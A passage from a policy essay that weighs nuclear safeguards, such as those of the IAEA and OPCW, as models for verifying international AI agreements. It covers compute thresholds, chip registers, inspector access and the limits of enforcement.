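David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was charging that established companies are shaping rules that would keep competitors out. Evaluation could become expensive. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, which a small company could not match. But the waiting period would barely affect a small company without a frontier model. It would slow the leaders most, giving their rivals 60 to 90 days to catch up. The charge is stronger against rules that let companies choose their evaluators and control the evidence, because newcomers would have to pay for evaluations that did little to constrain the incumbents.

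### Statements on international agreement

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would operate only after something had gone wrong.

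Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These Chinese standards could cover training as well as release, but foreign inspectors would have no role unless China agreed to one.

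Britain has gone furthest in proposing independent checks. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

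## The dispute over nuclear safeguards as a model for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and others at OpenAI called for an international body like the IAEA to oversee the most powerful AI, and researchers have argued over the comparison since. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics usually object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard would work in a data centre.

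Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people writing about AI also tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while states check each other's weapons under arms control treaties. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably borrow from both. Inspectors would visit mostly commercial sites, as the IAEA's do, but each side might well send its own inspectors. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) found from a database of 33 treaties that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time.

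### Which IAEA tools could transfer

Most of this debate is about whether to create an "IAEA for AI". Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time. Some handle information that states provide, some handle what inspectors collect, and the rest draw on other sources such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent that could apply to AI models or computing hardware, then assesses how complex it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could be ready within a year.

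Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, journal articles and other public information | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's obligations | Companies publish more about compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low |

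Krawec rates the database as the most feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version collects new items twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. Krawec rates the hardware list low because no international body has the power to demand one. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chips as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year, but they assess only the method, while Krawec also considers whether any institution could require it.

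These ratings favour tools that would do little to catch a cheat. A developer with a secret training run would keep it out of the news and its voluntary reports. Krawec recommends comparing several sources of information, as the IAEA does, but at least one source has to be outside the developer's control. All three tools in the table depend on documents, and the table omits the cameras, seals and unattended counters that the IAEA relies on at CANDU reactors.

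### Can chips stand in for nuclear material?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few countries can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

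Supporters of the model reply that chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. Many steps in making AI chips each involve only one to three companies.

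Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different policies. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which fits export controls better than safeguards. Canada has plenty of uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA counts this material without trying to take it away. An AI agreement could likewise let both parties own millions of chips and require them only to account for each one. Smuggled chips would still be a problem, because they would probably be missing from the register. They would also be harder to find than smuggled plutonium because, as Ansari notes, chips give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

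Trained models are a bigger difficulty because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Belfield answers that although the finished model is intangible, training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, so inspectors could monitor training much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This works for a model trained from scratch, but not for one that starts from somebody else's checkpoint, as Cursor's did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore adds controls on weights as a second line of defence. Anyone who wanted to automate forbidden research would probably need a sufficiently capable model as well as unmonitored chips.

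Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, though they allow that superintelligence might be an exception. This is their most useful point for verification because it affects how thresholds can be justified. The IAEA can base its 8 kg figure on what a bomb requires, but a model does not change in a comparable way when its training passes 10^25 FLOP.

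They would rather strengthen standards bodies and existing regulators, citing the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as models. That approach would suit most uses of AI, but aviation standards were not designed to uncover a government's secret project.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Even defenders of training compute as a measure call it indirect. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer it because officials can measure it objectively and act before a dangerous model exists. Testing a model's abilities is more direct, but it comes later and can miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

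However, a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10^25. To keep catching such models, regulators would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level.

This would also make inspection harder. A run one-eighth the size, lasting just as long, would need one-eighth as many chips, so under Shavit's scheme inspectors would have to sample about eight times as many chips to have the same chance of finding it. Unregistered hardware would also become more dangerous, because the 10,000 unmonitored chips would reach the new threshold in about 36 days, compared with about 290 for the old one. The IAEA has not had to lower its figure for plutonium in this way.

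Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. This seems workable for a national regulator, but in a treaty every revision could reopen the negotiations, and a lower threshold would cover more companies that had reason to oppose it.

Compute spent after training also matters, because a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, with no new training run to count. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) therefore regards training compute as a useful near-term warning sign and expects that governments will have to change what they monitor. Belfield concedes that the case for an IAEA-style agency would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if algorithms improved enough to make such runs unnecessary.

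Restricting research would deal with better algorithms more directly, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explores ways to do this. But inspectors would then have to judge what researchers are working on, which is much harder than counting chips. They also couldn't rely on testing alone, because a test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which training runs deserve a closer look, but a poor way to certify that smaller runs are safe.

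Limits on compute may also only buy time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes focusing on using that time, or "adaptation buffer", to prepare for the spread of dangerous abilities.

### Would states let inspectors in?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the most detailed argument that nuclear safeguards might serve as a model for AI. He examined agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failures, but weaker, earlier systems did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

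Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could become no worse than those that states had already managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could expand later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

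The argument is encouraging but conditional. The chip technology is not ready, and Baker thought states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons. The absence of known failures also doesn't rule out undiscovered violations. Even a good system lasts only as long as the state cooperates. The system Baker considers strongest against the spread of weapons combines a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an additional protocol, and Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in 2021.

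Daley is more pessimistic about the politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed on-site inspection.

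Daley expects AI to produce a vicious circle. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which will make the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement will use that uncertainty to demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying. Better analysis could make this worse, because software that can detect a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can also reveal how a company does its research. Daley proposes joint tests of what each method detects and what it reveals, before either side commits to a treaty. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that research now could reduce the costs and security worries of a later agreement.

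AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the United States and China could start a slowdown without any new technology. Each would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and compute records, an arrangement the essay calls whole-lab inspection. It argues that the companies would lose few secrets, because foreign spies can already steal most of them.

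Inspectors with that much access could learn more than they would from a power meter. But the proposal works only if governments are willing to force companies to accept it, and the companies are cautious even with friendly outsiders. Anthropic, for example, declined to show a British parliamentary committee METR's full report, and it would presumably object far more strongly to Chinese government inspectors. The inspectors would also see only the companies they were sent to, so both countries would still need to track chips to find hidden projects.

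A shared sense of danger might change this. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the bombing of Japan had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before states created the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about the danger of AI. Belfield thinks that testing frontier models will supply evidence of it. That evidence may not be enough, however. Daley adds that the leading country has little reason to give its rival any warning if it believes that a large enough lead would be permanent.

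An international agency would also have to recruit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What detection achieves without enforcement

The IAEA can report a violation but can't punish one. Wasil uses Iran to show how much enforcement depends on powerful states. The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council, sanctions followed, and Iran eventually accepted the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States withdrew from the deal three years later.

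The OPCW has had similar trouble. After it found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW opened no official investigation. The United States and China are among the countries most likely to train the largest AI models, and as permanent members of the Security Council, either could veto action against itself.

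In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports creating such an agency but thinks it would not be enough. Brundage observes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors may also miss the details that matter most. They could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but it would be much harder to track the thousand largest, or to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

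Timing also makes enforcement harder. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which would have given other governments time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent warning for AI could be hours or even minutes, though nobody knows. A site as fast as Colossus 2 might complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a day, and the Security Council is unlikely to agree on a response that quickly. If inspectors find a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants chips that report during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious results, and penalties that both sides have agreed in advance.

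Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual compute readings should trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would remove one cause of delay, but the accused state could still keep the inspectors out.

Some people would respond to a refused inspection with force. A LessWrong post introducing the slowdown essay notes that when a state refuses inspectors access to an enrichment plant, other states may apply pressure and even destroy the plant. Attacks on Iran's enrichment plants left the IAEA unable to say where the enriched uranium was. Bombing a data centre could similarly destroy the chips and logs without revealing whether anyone had already copied the weights.

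Late detection can still deter a developer that expects to be punished. Such deterrence is more plausible within a country than between rival countries, because a government can fine a company under its jurisdiction, seize its chips or cut off its power. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also consider domestic AI governance both more urgent and more difficult than international frameworks.

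### Continuous monitoring without the refuelling comparison

Several writers have concluded that occasional inspections of AI developers would not be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose making continuous monitoring of compute the main safeguard and sending inspectors to investigate anomalies. The IAEA does something similar at CANDU reactors.

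They reach this conclusion in a different way. In their treaty data, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. That may partly reflect what these organisations were set up to do, since the body that watches for nuclear tests is largely a network of 337 monitoring facilities. The figure shows that inspectorates often choose continuous monitoring, but it doesn't show that continuous monitoring works better.

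Nobody in this debate appears to have compared AI training with reactors refuelled while running, or asked what inspectors lose when a process no longer has to stop. Whitlock and Trask contrasted these reactors with those that shut down to refuel, but wrote only about reactors.
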